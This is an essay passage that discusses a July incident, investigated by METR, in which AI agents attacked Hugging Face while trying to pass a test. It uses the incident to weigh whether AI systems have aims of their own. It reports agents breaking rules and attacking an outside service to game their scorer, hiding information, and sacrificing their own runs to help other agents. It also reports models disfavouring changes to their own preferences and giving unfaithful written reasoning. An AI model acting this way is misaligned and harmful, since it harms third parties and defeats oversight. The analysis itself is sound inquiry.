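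The agents' behaviour in the attack was clearly goal-directed. When one approach failed, they tried others, and they kept at it for days. They also pursued an instrumental goal that nobody had asked for, on a larger scale than in any laboratory blackmail scenario. The attack is weaker evidence of stable preferences, because nobody offered the agents a range of choices and checked whether their answers formed a ranking.

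It is harder to decide whether the agents adopted an aim that conflicted with the ones they were given. They broke the rules, but mostly to get the score the test had set as their goal, much as a student might steal an exam paper to get the mark his teachers want him to get.

The agents' help for one another is a better candidate for an aim of their own. Some agents risked, and sometimes ruined, their own tasks to run experiments that could only benefit the others. One that still had plenty of computing budget left wrote "Sacrifice rational" and agreed to end its run early. Nobody had told it to put other agents' scores above its own. But it believed the scorer would disqualify it and reckoned its chances might already be near zero, so it had little to lose by its own estimate. Other agents had also pressed it to go ahead, and it may have taken their requests for instructions. One researcher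 told METR that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases. The investigators did not examine whether this training explains the behaviour, and until somebody does, the help is weak evidence of an aim that nobody gave them.

METR's figures on motives come only from agents that joined the attack, so they don't show a typical agent's motives. The three people investigating had far too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR says it can't rule out that the model lied. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details, although METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

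One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. A commenter on the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and hiding information helped. Both may be right. The simpler explanation makes the incident less mysterious but doesn't change what happened to Hugging Face.

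### Where behaviour stops helping

The clerk who used Pascal's machine chose every step of the sum, but no person chose to attack Hugging Face, and one can't explain the attack without mentioning what the agents were trying to achieve and what they believed. They went to enormous trouble over a scorer that was never there, which makes them more like Richard Taylor's alchemist, who looks for a stone that doesn't exist, than like a homing torpedo. The best short account of what they did is that they wanted to pass the test, and nobody could have said anything like that about Pascal's machine.

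The behaviour of AI systems doesn't show where their aims came from, so no record of what an agent did in July can prove that it had an aim of its own. To prove that, one would have to trace the aim back and find that neither the prompt nor the training had put it there.

What the agents write about themselves is also weaker evidence than what they do. They learned to write from people, who often write about wanting things, so a model would probably produce such sentences whether or not it wanted anything. The written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the answer, either. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint that often changed their answers, but the models reported using it only 20–30% of the time.

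Looking inside the machine can help a little. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read the maze model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model was and where the exit lay. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. A model that walks into a wall may be lost, or it may not be trying to reach the exit, and such a map helps to tell which. However, a maze is far simpler than the work of an agent that runs for days, and a map of the exit does not show that the model cares whether it gets there.

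A harder test still is whether a system has desires about its own desires, as Frankfurt's addict does. Mazeika and colleagues came near this test when they had models rank futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank such futures low when the reversal affected a strong preference. They add that this does not show models actively resisting change. It also doesn't show that models have desires about their desires, because a wanton that can plan would also rather keep its appetites. A horse that stopped wanting oats, for example, would end up with fewer of them. Frankfurt's addict, however, would be glad to lose his strongest craving. The equivalent in July would have been an agent that wanted a passing score as much as the others did but wished that it didn't.
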